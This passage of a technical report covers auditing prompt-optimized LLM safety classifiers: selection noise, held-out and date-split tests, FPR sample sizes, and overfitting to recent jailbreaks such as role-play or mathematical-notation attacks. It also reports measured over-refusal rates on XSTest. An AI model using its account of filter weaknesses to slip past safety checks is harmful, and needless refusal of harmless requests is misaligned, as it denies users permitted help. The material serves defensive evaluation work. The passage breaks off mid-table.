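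The formula is even less accurate if σ is calculated from each candidate's own scores instead of the differences. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) examined their own program for choosing statistical models, which had used the test data to pick its winner. The resulting bias was 0.27 points of accuracy, about a fifth of what the formula gave with the wrong σ. When they corrected the whole comparison, the program's win rate against two competitors fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. A gain can disappear for reasons other than selection noise. Picking on the test data explained only 4.8 points of this drop, and most of the rest came from the program using more computing time than its rivals.

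### GEPA and SkillOpt on held-out data

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) compared validation gains with results on held-out tasks. It used HotpotQA, which asks questions about supplied paragraphs, and MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. Neither involves safety classification, but the optimizers select prompts in the same way.

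They tested four conditions on two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B:

- a one-line prompt, as the baseline
- the best prompt that GEPA found, starting from that line
- the one-line prompt plus a document of advice written by SkillOpt, an optimizer that makes a few edits at a time and keeps them only if the validation score rises
- a prompt written by hand

Each condition faced the same 500 held-out questions from HotpotQA and 250 from MATH-500.

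For the DeepSeek runs, they also simulated what luck alone would produce. They took the item-by-item differences between the selected prompt and the original, shifted them to average zero, and resampled them with random signs to imitate candidates with no real advantage. They kept the best of k imitations and repeated the exercise 20,000 times. All figures in this table are in points:

| DeepSeek run | Validation items | Candidates | Formula | Simulated luck: median | Simulated luck: 95th percentile | Validation gain | Held-out gain |
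|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 4.6 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 9.1 | +0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 9.8 | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 4.9 | +6.0 | +4.4 |

The GEPA rows use a composite of correctness, format and completed calls. The SkillOpt rows use overlap with the reference answer for HotpotQA and exact matches for MATH-500.

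Three of the four validation gains were smaller than the median gain from chance alone, and none of those three persisted on the held-out questions. The worst case, SkillOpt on HotpotQA, came from the only edit accepted out of 20, which added an instruction to include attached qualifiers, so that an answer might be "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". This helped on a handful of validation questions, but on the held-out ones the answers became longer and matched the references less often. Giummarra and colleagues attribute the harm to the finished document as a whole, since GEPA's prompt contained similar advice and did much less harm. The hand-written prompt also scored 2.1 points lower than the single line on HotpotQA.

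GEPA's gain on MATH-500 was larger than 95% of the simulated ones, and it transferred. Exact matches rose from 85.2% to 90.8%. The researchers read every problem whose result had changed. In 12 of the 18 that went from wrong to right, the original response had run out of output space before giving a usable answer. In the other six, it had given a correct answer in a format that the scorer rejected. They found no case in which the new prompt had corrected faulty mathematics. A classifier could gain in the same way by producing a readable VIOLATION or SAFE more often. That would be a real improvement, but it wouldn't show that the classifier applied the policy more accurately.

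The Qwen runs make it harder to use the simulation as a pass mark. SkillOpt's validation score on HotpotQA rose by 15.6 points, almost twice the formula's figure for the same run on DeepSeek, yet its held-out score fell by 3.2 points. Giummarra and colleagues did not simulate luck for Qwen, but noise alone seems unlikely to explain a gap that large. On MATH-500, SkillOpt gained 6 points in validation and 3.6 on held-out problems, but the held-out gain was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. GEPA kept the original line for HotpotQA and raised exact matches on MATH-500 from 82.8% to 90.4%.

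Each of these results also comes from a single optimizer run. An earlier Qwen run with server failures produced a different SkillOpt document for HotpotQA, which lost only 0.3 points. A small validation gain is therefore weak evidence of improvement, and even a large gain still needs a test on held-out data.

### Small validation sets and good starting prompts

Hu and Tang measured the overstatement more systematically. In a study whose design they fixed in advance, small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting banking queries (Banking77) and solving school mathematics. Each loop compared candidate instructions on the same 16, 64 or 256 items, and the researchers scored the final instruction on 600 held-out items. The final validation score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the held-out items when loops used 16 items, and 1 to 5 points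 higher when they used 256.

They also ran GEPA on a newer Qwen model, starting either from a basic prompt or from the best one that GEPA had already found. These are the gains in points:

| Starting prompt | Validation items | TREC, validation | TREC, held-out | Banking77, validation | Banking77, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA's earlier best | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
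| GEPA's earlier best | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The second and third rows are closest to the case of a team that reoptimizes a live filter every week. The team's current prompt is already decent, so little real improvement is left to find, but the noise is just as large. In the loops that Hu and Tang tracked most closely, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace, depending on the model and task.

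Reusing the same items in every round also means that a prompt that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, which later candidates have to beat. This may block harmful changes, but it may also keep a better prompt from replacing a mediocre one. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in, though their experiments do not isolate it.

DSPy's optimizer has the same problem at an intermediate sample size. Cui and colleagues found that it chose candidates by their scores on batches of 35 items, and that these scores exceeded test accuracy by up to 14 points. In 35% of runs, it found nothing better than the default instruction. If a prompt is right 85% of the time, its measured accuracy on 35 random items has a standard error of about 6 points, so a 14-point overstatement isn't surprising once an optimizer has picked the best of several scores.

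Letting the optimizer search freely and measuring the result on other data is more dependable than setting a stricter rule for accepting changes. Hu and Tang tried significance tests, a threshold calibrated on earlier runs, and a rule that chose the winner on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half. None of these reliably beat accepting any improvement. The significance tests rejected so many good changes that they lost 7.4 and 12.3 points of the gain on TREC with the two models tested. A larger validation set raised held-out accuracy in some settings, but not in GEPA's.

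### A fresh test set for each release

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that choosing the prompt with the best score biases that score even when nobody trains the model. The final score therefore has to come from a held-out test set.

An optimizer can also copy details of the examples into the prompt. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for software that checks citations, warns that prompt optimizers "leak by default", because the rewriting model reads feedback on individual failures. Its developers used GEPA to tune a checker that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave the optimizer only the development data and took every published figure, including the FPR, from a separate test set. They also released the optimized prompt so that anyone can check it for copied examples. An auditor of a safety classifier could ask for both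 a separate test set and the optimized prompt.

A small set of unused items removes the bias but leaves considerable uncertainty. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 such items, which took a tenth as much computation as evaluating candidates in the loop. This removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error of the estimated gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many real gains. With the forum's σ of 0.3, the team would need about 860 messages to measure a gain to within 2 points either way.

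The team also can't keep reusing the same held-out messages. Once it changes the prompt in response to the score on those messages, they have influenced the prompt and are no longer held out. A forum that released a new prompt every week and tested each on 500 fresh messages would need 26,000 expert labels a year, which is a good reason to release less often.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, evaluate candidates with a method called SIREN. After the search stops, they freeze a shortlist of candidates and take a pool of examples that the optimizer has not used. SIREN splits this pool in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to weight the candidates and the other to score the weighted mixture, and it then averages the results. On multiple-choice questions in mathematics and law, the best candidate's score on the whole pool was on average 1 to 3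 points higher than SIREN's reference value.

Not all of that difference is luck. At the setting used in the experiments, a candidate that scores 5 points higher gets only about 5% more weight, so SIREN's figure is close to the shortlist's average, and some of the winners may really have been better than average. SIREN can help a team judge whether its tuning procedure is worth running. For an auditor who has to approve one particular prompt, a fresh test of that prompt is more direct evidence.

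### Reusing a test set

A team that consults the same test set many times will overfit to it more slowly if software limits what each check reveals. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes an algorithm for this called Thresholdout, which compares a candidate's average score on the development data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, it confirms only that they are close. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out average with calibrated random noise added. The team learns so little about the held-out examples that it cannot easily tailor the next prompt to them.

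With n held-out examples, Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with n, as long as the number that expose overfitting grows no faster than n². *The Generic Holdout*, which proposes an alternative, describes the reusable holdout as allowing only on the order of n² adaptive queries, meaning questions that depend on earlier answers. The forum can't work out from these growth rates how many prompts it can test on 500 messages, and the noise Thresholdout adds makes small improvements harder to see.

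The second algorithm, SparseValidate, suits a release process better. The team asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether accuracy is at least 90%, and sees only the answer. Ten answers can form at most 1,024 different sequences, so they can influence the team's choices in at most 1,024 ways. If each test has a one-in-a-million chance of misleading the team about a prompt chosen without reference to the data, the chance after ten answers is still at most about one in a thousand.

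An operator can use the idea without the full algorithm by having someone outside the optimization team hold the test set and report only whether a prompt has passed. The drawback is that the team can't see which messages failed, so engineers would have to investigate failures on other data.

### Bounds computed from the prompt

Another approach needs no test set at all. A generalization bound is a mathematical guarantee that the true error rate is no higher than a certain figure, with a stated probability. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, adapted a family of such bounds to prompts. In its standard form, for a single prompt, the bound is roughly

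true error ≤ measured error + √((L + ln(m/δ)) / 2m)

Here m is the number of labelled examples, δ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails, and L measures how surprising the prompt is to a language model. L is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the prompt's exact wording. A short, natural prompt has a low L, which gives a tighter bound because there are few such prompts, so an optimizer is less likely to find one that fits the examples by luck.

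Madras and colleagues tried this on the Ethos hate-speech comments, with 150 to 300 examples and a tighter variant of the formula. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had the best upper bound on its error rate, 46.8%, and its error rate on test data was 11.2%. When they optimized for accuracy alone, the resulting prompt was longer and listed race, religion and other characteristics. Its error was lower on the examples used for tuning (8.7% against 13.1%) but higher on the test data (14.1% against 11.2%), and its bound was 163%, which guarantees nothing. The differences in test error were within the margin of uncertainty.

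Earlier bounds of this kind were too loose to be useful with so few examples, so 46.8% is progress, but no operator could approve a filter based on it. The bound would be much looser for the long prompts that optimizers write. If a page of rules had an L of 1,000, the standard formula would require about 200,000 examples to guarantee, with 90% confidence, that the true error was within 5 points of the measured one. A fresh test set could support the same guarantee with about 460 examples, because the prompt was fixed before anyone looked at them. For now, the more practical lesson is that an optimizer's objective should probably penalize length and odd wording.

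### How many permitted items a low false positive rate needs

Even a clean test set can be too small to support a claim about the FPR. Suppose the forum tests its new prompt on 300 permitted messages and none are flagged. If the true FPR were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the FPR is below about 1%, but it cannot say that the FPR is zero. To claim an FPR below about 0.1% with the same confidence, it would need to test 3,000 permitted messages and have none flagged. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the FPR after a test with no false positives is 3 divided by the number of permitted messages tested.

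Every wrong flag raises the requirement:

| Permitted messages wrongly flagged | Messages needed to support an FPR below 1% | Messages needed to support an FPR below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | about 475 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 1,050 | about 10,500 |

The smallest test in each column can also reject good prompts. A prompt with a true FPR of 0.5%, well under a limit of 1%, would get through 300 messages without a wrong flag only 22% of the time. A team that wants good prompts to pass should plan a larger test that allows a few errors, and set the number allowed before it sees any results.

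These figures hold only for a prompt chosen before the test. If 30 candidates all had a true FPR of 1% and the team tested each on a separate set of 300 messages, there would be a 78% chance that at least one produced no false positives. On a shared set the chance would be lower, because the candidates tend to make the same mistakes, but the winner's clean record would still be weaker evidence of a low FPR than it looks. The messages also have to be reasonably independent. Three hundred replies from one argument about a council budget provide little evidence about the FPR on the rest of the forum.

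Permitted messages are easy to find on a forum where 999 in 1,000 are harmless, but having people check 3,000 of them at a minute each takes 50 hours.

The team has to check some labels, because labelling errors can be more common than the errors it wants to measure. Cui and colleagues found 162 test items, 4.6% of the total, on which prompts from three optimizers gave the same supposedly wrong answer in every run. They reviewed these items by hand, and most turned out to be mislabelled. Those were general classification datasets, and a forum's labels may be better. But if even one in 200 messages labelled as permitted is really a violation, a perfect classifier will appear to have an FPR of 0.5% and will fail a limit of 0.1%.

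## Overfitting to recent attacks

A fresh test set guards against selection noise, but it can't show how a prompt will handle attacks that nobody has seen yet. Attackers change their wording, often in response to the filter, and a prompt optimized on last month's failures may fit those failures too closely.

Suppose a group of users on the forum spends September writing veiled threats about cars. The optimizer receives the ones the classifier missed and adds a rule: "Answer VIOLATION if the message mentions a fault in a named person's car." The validation score rises, and so does the score on September threats that the optimizer never saw, because those are also about cars. In October the same users switch to threats about front doors and garden sheds, and the new rule catches none of them. The rule also flags a harmless message in which a neighbour tells Sam about a broken tail light.

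The September gain was real, unlike a gain from selection noise, and a held-out set ten times as large would have confirmed it. The prompt works on new messages of the same kind but fails on new kinds of message.

The optimization loop tends to produce rules that overfit to recent attacks. In each round, the rewriting model receives a handful of failures, and the easiest edit that fixes them is often a description of those failures. No step in the loop removes a rule when attackers stop using the attack that prompted it, so the prompt also tends to grow.

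### A definition and a measure

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, study this problem under the name prompt distributional overfitting. They define a gap:

gap = error on data of a different kind − error on the data used for optimization

Prompt distributional overfitting occurs when optimization lowers the error on its own data while the gap widens.

The new prompt can be better even if the gap grows. If the forum's rewrite cut the error on September threats from 20% to 5% and the error on October threats from 25% to 22%, the gap would grow from 5 points to 17, but the new prompt would be better in both months. An auditor therefore needs the error on the new kind of data as well as the gap, which measures how far the September score overstates the prompt's performance in October.

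Fu and colleagues also propose a measure of how badly a prompt uses its length:

inefficiency = length in tokens × (1 − average scope of its rules)

A token is a word or part of a word. A rule's scope is its average relevance, from 0 to 1, to the inputs that the prompt should handle. For a counting task, "list each item before giving the total" has a wide scope, and a rule that tomatoes count as vegetables has a narrow one. A 100-token prompt with an average scope of 0.8 has an inefficiency of 20. If the prompt grows to 400 tokens and its average scope falls to 0.4, its inefficiency rises to 240.

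A safety rule can be narrow and still be useful. The forum would want a rule about threats against poll workers, even though it would apply to very few messages. If an auditor calculated scope over live traffic, where one message in a thousand is violating, almost every rule about violations would look narrow. It makes more sense to calculate scope over violating and borderline messages, and to check each narrow rule against the written policy before calling it a defect.

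### How TextReg filters out patches

Fu and colleagues' optimizer, TextReg, never calculates the inefficiency figure. It can measure length exactly, but it uses a language model to judge whether the rules are getting narrower.

Before each rewrite, TextReg uses a model to sort the proposed corrections into general rules, case-specific patches, and style changes. It keeps only the general rules, restated without names, numbers or details from the example. To help with the sorting, it keeps a list of previously accepted rules and counts how often each has come up again. After the rewrite, another model call compares the old and new prompts. If the prompt has grown by more than 20%, or its rules seem narrower, TextReg requests a shorter or more general next version. Fixing errors takes priority over these requests.

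The recurrence count could mislead a team that is responding to a wave of attacks. A correction about cars would recur often in September and look like a general rule. Recurrence is evidence that a correction is general only if the examples come from varied sources.

The tests used reasoning tasks, not safety classification. In one, a puzzle describes people swapping objects and asks who ends up with what. Fu and colleagues optimized prompts on puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven. They compared TextReg with TextGrad, an optimizer that rewrites a prompt from written criticism of its outputs, and with REVOLVE, which also considers how the outputs have changed over earlier rounds. These are the accuracies in percent:

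| Test puzzles | TextGrad | REVOLVE | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three objects, held out | 89.8 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| Five objects | 59.4 | 62.3 | 68.4 |
| Seven objects | 57.7 | 58.8 | 64.1 |

The first row comes from one test model and the others are averages over four different ones, so the drop between rows reflects both the change of model and the harder puzzles. Scores within each row can be compared fairly. TextGrad scored best on held-out puzzles of the kind it was optimized on, which had three objects, and worst on both harder kinds, so a team that tested only on three objects would have picked the prompt that did worst on the harder puzzles.

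Part of TextReg's advantage comes from more computation. It makes 174 model calls per run for feedback and rewriting, compared with TextGrad's 84. With 180 calls, TextGrad's accuracy on seven objects rose to 63.6%, nearly level with TextReg's, but it still trailed by more than five points on five objects.

Over 12 rounds, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 tokens to an average of 351, while their accuracy on seven-object puzzles of two types fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts reached 160 tokens and 47.0% accuracy. REVOLVE's prompts were the shortest, at 131 tokens, but their accuracy was only 43.9%. A long prompt is a reason to look for narrow rules, although short prompts may also contain them.

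### Optimizing on hard cases alone

A safety team naturally gives its optimizer the attacks that got through. *STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows, again on reasoning tasks, that accuracy can eventually fall when an optimizer sees only failures. In one run, it rose from 74.1% to 88.9% and then fell to 73.2% after 12 rounds, by which time the prompt had more than 1,000 tokens.

They also reproduce an overgrown prompt for answering yes-or-no questions. One instruction is to define what counts as a "project", including TV shows, movies, specials and spinoffs, presumably because of one training question. Another is to check the conclusion against a known correct answer, which the model wouldn't have.

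Their remedy, STEVE, tests each candidate on two small sets: four failures, and 20 examples drawn from those the original prompt handled correctly. It accepts a candidate only if

gain on the failures > λ × loss on the preserved examples

where λ starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.1 each round. Removing this check lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 3.5 points on three tasks. That is much milder than the collapse in the single run, and the test sets had only 100 questions each.

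With these settings, the check would be far too lenient for a safety classifier. A candidate that caught one of four previously missed threats (a gain of 25%) but wrongly flagged two of 20 permitted messages (a loss of 10%) would pass in each of the first ten rounds. Twenty messages are also too few to reliably detect a lower rate of false flags, since a prompt with an FPR of 5% would flag none of them 36% of the time. A safety team could still use this kind of check but would need hundreds or thousands of permitted messages and a much larger λ.

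Xu and colleagues found that feedback from correctly answered examples made the rewrites worse, so they use those examples only for checking. ERGO uses both correct and incorrect verdicts as feedback. Which approach works better for safety rules is an open question, but the process has to include correctly answered examples either way. They can't replace a test on new kinds of attack, because the original prompt already handled them.

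### Sangfor's six updates

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed production record of a safety classifier that follows recent attacks. The security company Sangfor has updated its classifier with SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails) since April 2026. SESG retrains the classifier's weights rather than editing a prompt, but the record is still relevant because each update starts from the latest failures and has to avoid worsening the classifier's performance on everything else.

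A round begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm that a new threat has got past the live classifier. They supply a description and at least 30 examples. Language models use these to write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless, and software checks the labels. SESG keeps every example that the live classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, plus some of the easy ones. It then trains a new classifier from the original base model on the data from all rounds so far, so nothing from a failed round carries over. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process.

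The release rule uses F1 scores in percent:

- If F1 on the new threat is below 90, SESG generates new training data.
- If it is at least 95, and F1 on no earlier threat has fallen by more than 5 points, SESG releases the new version.
- In all other cases, SESG trains the classifier further and tests it again.

People take over if the automated process repeatedly fails to handle a threat. This happened with one of the 15 threats from April to June, an attack in languages that the data-writing models handle poorly.

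Ming and colleagues report six of the rounds in detail. The table shows F1 on each threat, in the order in which Sangfor dealt with them:

| Threat | Original version | Version just before its round | Version after its round | Sixth update | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 93.6 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 18.8 |
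| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 70.1 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 86.4 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 92.5 |

Each round fixed the threat that prompted it, and F1 on threats Sangfor had already dealt with never fell by as much as one point between consecutive versions.

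The earlier rounds helped much less against later threats. Five updates raised F1 on mathematical notation from 58.0 to 68.7, and the sixth, which targeted it, raised it to 97.0. Sangfor chose these threats because they had got past the classifier, so low scores before each round are expected. Still, an operator who looked only at the final version's scores would think the classifier could handle new threats, while the scores just before each round suggest that the next one will also get through at first.

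The test sets vary in size. The one for dangerous safety advice has 128 harmful and 56 harmless items, so its score of 99.2 reflects about two errors. Even a perfect result on the harmless items would only show that the FPR was below about 5%.

Ming and colleagues also tested the classifier on three sets of published attacks that SESG had not trained on, where the final version had F1 scores of 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4. These sets contain only harmful items, so false positives are impossible and F1 overstates the classifier's performance. On these sets, an F1 of 92.4 means a TPR of about 86%.

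On six general safety benchmarks, F1 stayed roughly level:

| Benchmark | Original version | Lowest of the six updates | Sixth update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 86.3 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 86.6 |
| XSTest | 79.7 | 80.9 | 82.7 |
| OpenAI's moderation data | 77.0 | 73.8 | 76.8 |
| CHi-S | 88.5 | 88.5 | 91.6 |
| S-Eval | 93.7 | 91.1 | 94.7 |

The exception is the gambling update, after which F1 on OpenAI's moderation data fell from 77.8 to 73.8. The next update recovered most of the loss. The release rule covers only the new threat and earlier ones, so it would not have blocked an update that caused an even larger drop on a general benchmark. It also compares each version only with the one before, so small losses can add up over several releases.

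### What AdaptiveGuard missed

AdaptiveGuard, the other system in the comparison, also retrains its classifier, but only on inputs that its detector flags as unlike normal traffic and therefore possible jailbreaks. Dangerous safety advice and false claims about territory read like ordinary sentences, so the detector flagged none of them and the classifier was never trained on them. The detector flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples of the other four threats. Ming and colleagues still gave AdaptiveGuard all of SESG's training examples for those four, so its scores on them are generous.

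They ran this comparison themselves, on threats that SESG had been built to fix, so it is not a neutral comparison. The difference in how the two systems find failures is more informative. At Sangfor, a bank might notice gambling requests in its traffic and report them. A prompt optimizer also depends on this step, because it can learn only from failures that a person or a program has labelled. If a forum collects its failures with software that detects strange messages, its prompt will get better at classifying strange messages.

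Ming and colleagues think that systems which refine rules or prompts will miss attacks in a new form because none of the accumulated rules will match, but they don't test this. Their prediction is plausible for a prompt full of narrow patches, but a language model given a broad rule can apply it to wording that isn't in the rule.

### Reacting to form instead of intent

Sangfor's role-play case shows how a classifier can learn what attacks look like without learning what makes them harmful. The original version flagged 97.4% of the harmful role-play prompts in the test set, but also 66.87% of the harmless ones. In one harmless example, a user asks the model to play a Roman fire chief who tells a crowd to leave a burning bathhouse in good order.

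After the update, the TPR was 97.7% and the FPR was 1.71%. Nearly all of the improvement was on harmless prompts, which would have been hard to predict from the original F1 of 84.1. However, the 66.87% isn't an estimate for live traffic, because Sangfor built the test set partly from harmless messages that the classifier had wrongly flagged.

SESG corrected the problem by including harmless examples that match the new attacks in style or subject. For a new style, it rewrites ordinary harmless requests in that style. For a new subject, such as gambling, every harmless example is on that subject but has a legitimate purpose. Training also needed some easy examples. When Ming and colleagues used only examples that were hard for the old classifier, F1 fell by about 9 points on both gambling and role-play. STEVE had a similar result, although it changes a prompt rather than weights.

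The release rule alone might not have caught the problem. The role-play test set has 1,260 harmful prompts and 643 harmless ones. A version that caught every harmful prompt could wrongly flag 132 of the harmless ones, about one in five, and still have an F1 of 95. An operator who adopts Sangfor's rule should add a separate limit on the FPR for each threat.

A single sentence in a prompt can overfit in the same way. If the forum's optimizer is given 40 threats that begin "Shame if" and no harmless messages that do, a rule against that opening will catch all 40 with no false positives in that data.

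### Leaving out a whole family of attacks

To find out whether a prompt has learned more than the latest attacks, an auditor can test it on a type of attack that the optimizer has never seen. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) sets out the procedure for a trained detector of attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions:

1. Choose one family of attacks and remove it from both the training and the validation data.
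2. Split the harmless prompts into separate training, validation and test sets.
3. Train on the remaining families.
4. Test on the missing family and the unused harmless prompts.
5. Repeat for each family.

The detector caught 99.98% of attacks from the missing families on average and had no false positives. But there were only four families, all with the same goal, so the result is weak evidence of how the detector would do on a different kind of attack.

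In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found that classifiers did worse on datasets left out of training. Fomin trained small classifiers on the internal activity of language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, and measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. With one of the models, AUC was 0.997 on held-out items from the training datasets and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Across four models, leaving out whole datasets lowered AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points compared with ordinary cross-validation.

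Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a classifier could often get the label right by recognizing the source. For example, the style of a collection of office emails was enough to mark a text as harmless. This explains only part of the gap, because 12.5 points remained when Fomin used only datasets with a reasonable mix of both labels. The classifiers had no written rules, but an optimizer that rewrites rules can exploit the same kind of shortcut if all the forum's threats come from one thread and all its permitted messages come from another.

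The test is also unreliable when near-copies of a prompt fall on both sides of the split, as some will if one threat appears in the data with ten small changes. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of an attack detector on 16 public benchmarks, includes a check that keeps near-duplicates and variants of the same original prompt on the same side of the split. It also uses one decision threshold for all the benchmarks, with an overall FPR of at most 1%, because choosing a new threshold for each would make the detector look better than it could be in use.

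For an optimized prompt, the full procedure means running the optimizer again for every family. With eight families, the forum's team would get eight prompts, none of which is the one it plans to release, so their average score measures the tuning procedure rather than the released prompt. To test the prompt it will release, the team has to keep at least one family away from the optimizer permanently, which leaves known attacks out of the feedback. This omission is easier to accept for a mild form of harassment than for credible threats of violence.

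The training data for the classifier's language model may include descriptions of a published attack. If so, the attack isn't new to the classifier, even if it was withheld from the optimizer.

### Splitting by date

An auditor can also optimize on data up to a certain date and test on later data. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) did this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

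Piet and colleagues retrained a detector every week on its own labels, with no new human labels, and reduced missed attacks from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This worked because the attacks changed slowly enough for the detector to label most of each week's variants correctly. They warn that the method fails against completely new attacks. Training on unchecked labels also lets attackers feed the detector misleading examples.

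A rise to 5.5% is probably a mild case. The data contain general-purpose jailbreaks written by people, many taken from a public website, and the study assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or try to get around it. Forum users whose messages have just been removed know that a filter exists and may try to get around it.

The auditor should date each attack by when it first appeared. A message from October may be a copy of an attack from June, and a test full of such copies would make the prompt look more durable than it is. The auditor should also check when the underlying language model's training data ends, since a newer model's data may already include information about October's attacks.

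A team that releases often can get a date split with almost no extra work. Before it optimizes on October's failures, it scores the September prompt on a random sample of October's labelled messages. The sample has to include attacks that the September prompt caught, because a set of only its failures would always give it a TPR of zero. If TPR drops in the same way every month, the optimizer is probably writing rules that catch old attacks but do little to catch new ones.

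### Pairing each attack with a harmless text

The role-play case suggests a test that a team can run on any prompt. For each attack, someone writes a harmless message of the same form. The forum could add plain versions of both:

| | Plain wording | "Shame if" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | "I'm going to damage your car, Sam." | "Shame if your brakes failed tomorrow, Sam." |
| No threat | "The bakery shuts at noon, Sam." | "Shame if you missed the bakery, Sam." |

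A classifier that responds to the threat flags the top row, while one that responds to the form flags the right-hand column. The plain threat is worth including because a classifier that misses it doesn't recognize the harm in any wording.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of trained jailbreak detectors, tests part of this design by running the same harmful requests with and without the attack wording. One of its existing attack sets repeated a single request with small variations, so a high score might have meant only that a detector recognized that request. The study therefore built a new set of 850 different requests.

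Other test sets include harmless prompts that resemble attacks. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the NotInject dataset consists of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks on AI agents. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested a jailbreak filter on 1,000 harmless prompts, of which only 100 were role-play. A filter that blocked all 100 and no other harmless prompts would have an overall FPR of just 10%, so an audit needs to report the result for matched items separately.

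The simplest score is the share of pairs in which the classifier gets both messages right. A rule that flags every "Shame if" message has a TPR of 100% on those threats but gets no pairs right. The score shows whether the classifier can tell a threat from a message that only sounds like one. It doesn't estimate errors on live traffic, where such close cases are rare.

### Fixed and adaptive attack sets

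All of these designs can use a fixed list of attacks. In adaptive red-teaming, testers or software choose or revise each new attempt based on how the system has responded. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru et al., 2026) found that language models that looked fairly safe on a fixed set of prompts could look much less safe after software revised the prompts against them. The study tested the models themselves, not safety classifiers.

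Chang and colleagues tested a filter that stores attacks it has missed and compares new inputs with them, so it updates without retraining. When the store started empty, detection rose from 3.3% to 80% after an average of 90 attacks. With a full store, the filter caught 98% to 100% of attacks built from fixed templates or simple disguises. It was less consistent against methods that adjust each attempt to the target model's answers, catching only 70% to 91% of attacks from two of them, 81% to 94% from a third, and all attacks from two others. The attackers were adapting to the chatbot, not to the filter, so someone who probed the filter directly might do better.

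Adaptive tests also miss some kinds of attack. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used adaptive red-teaming to find weaknesses in a language model and in the reward model that scores its answers during training, and then retrained both. Before retraining, 63.5% of attempts exposed a weakness, compared with 4.3% in a second round afterwards. But the method builds its attacks from a fixed list of subjects, roles, goals and tactics, and Liang and colleagues say that it may miss long conversations and doesn't cover some known types of attack. The 4.3% is therefore closer to a result on held-out attacks of the same kind than to an estimate for new kinds.

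They also argue that removing the last weaknesses would make the model refuse too many harmless requests. In one supporting comparison, leaving out the training examples meant to prevent needless refusals raised the model's safety score on one benchmark from 97% to 99%, but it also raised wrong refusals on XSTest from 10% to 19%. Feedback that consists only of successful attacks similarly pushes an optimizer toward rules that block harmless requests.

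Fixed sets are better for comparing two versions, because both are tested on the same items. Results from adaptive tests depend on the testers' skill and the number of attempts, so a fall from ten successful attacks to five may only mean that the testers had less time. An auditor needs both kinds of test and a record of the effort put into the adaptive one. The team should also keep some of the adaptive findings, preferably a whole type of attack, away from the optimizer, because a good score on attacks that were included in the feedback shows only that the optimizer has patched them.

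## Unannounced changes in what gets blocked

An optimized prompt can also start blocking ordinary messages that have nothing to do with an attack. On the forum, the sentence in the prompt that caught the remark about Sam's brakes also blocked people who wanted Councillor Reyes voted out. This is a scope change, meaning a change in which kinds of content the filter blocks, whether or not anyone decided on it. Policy teams make scope changes on purpose, after discussion, but an optimizer can make one in an edit that looks like tidying, and the prompt's score may go up.

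### Five edits that change the scope

Each edit in this table changes a few words of the forum's original prompt. The last column gives a message that a classifier following the new text would probably treat differently.

| Edit | Before | After | Message and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
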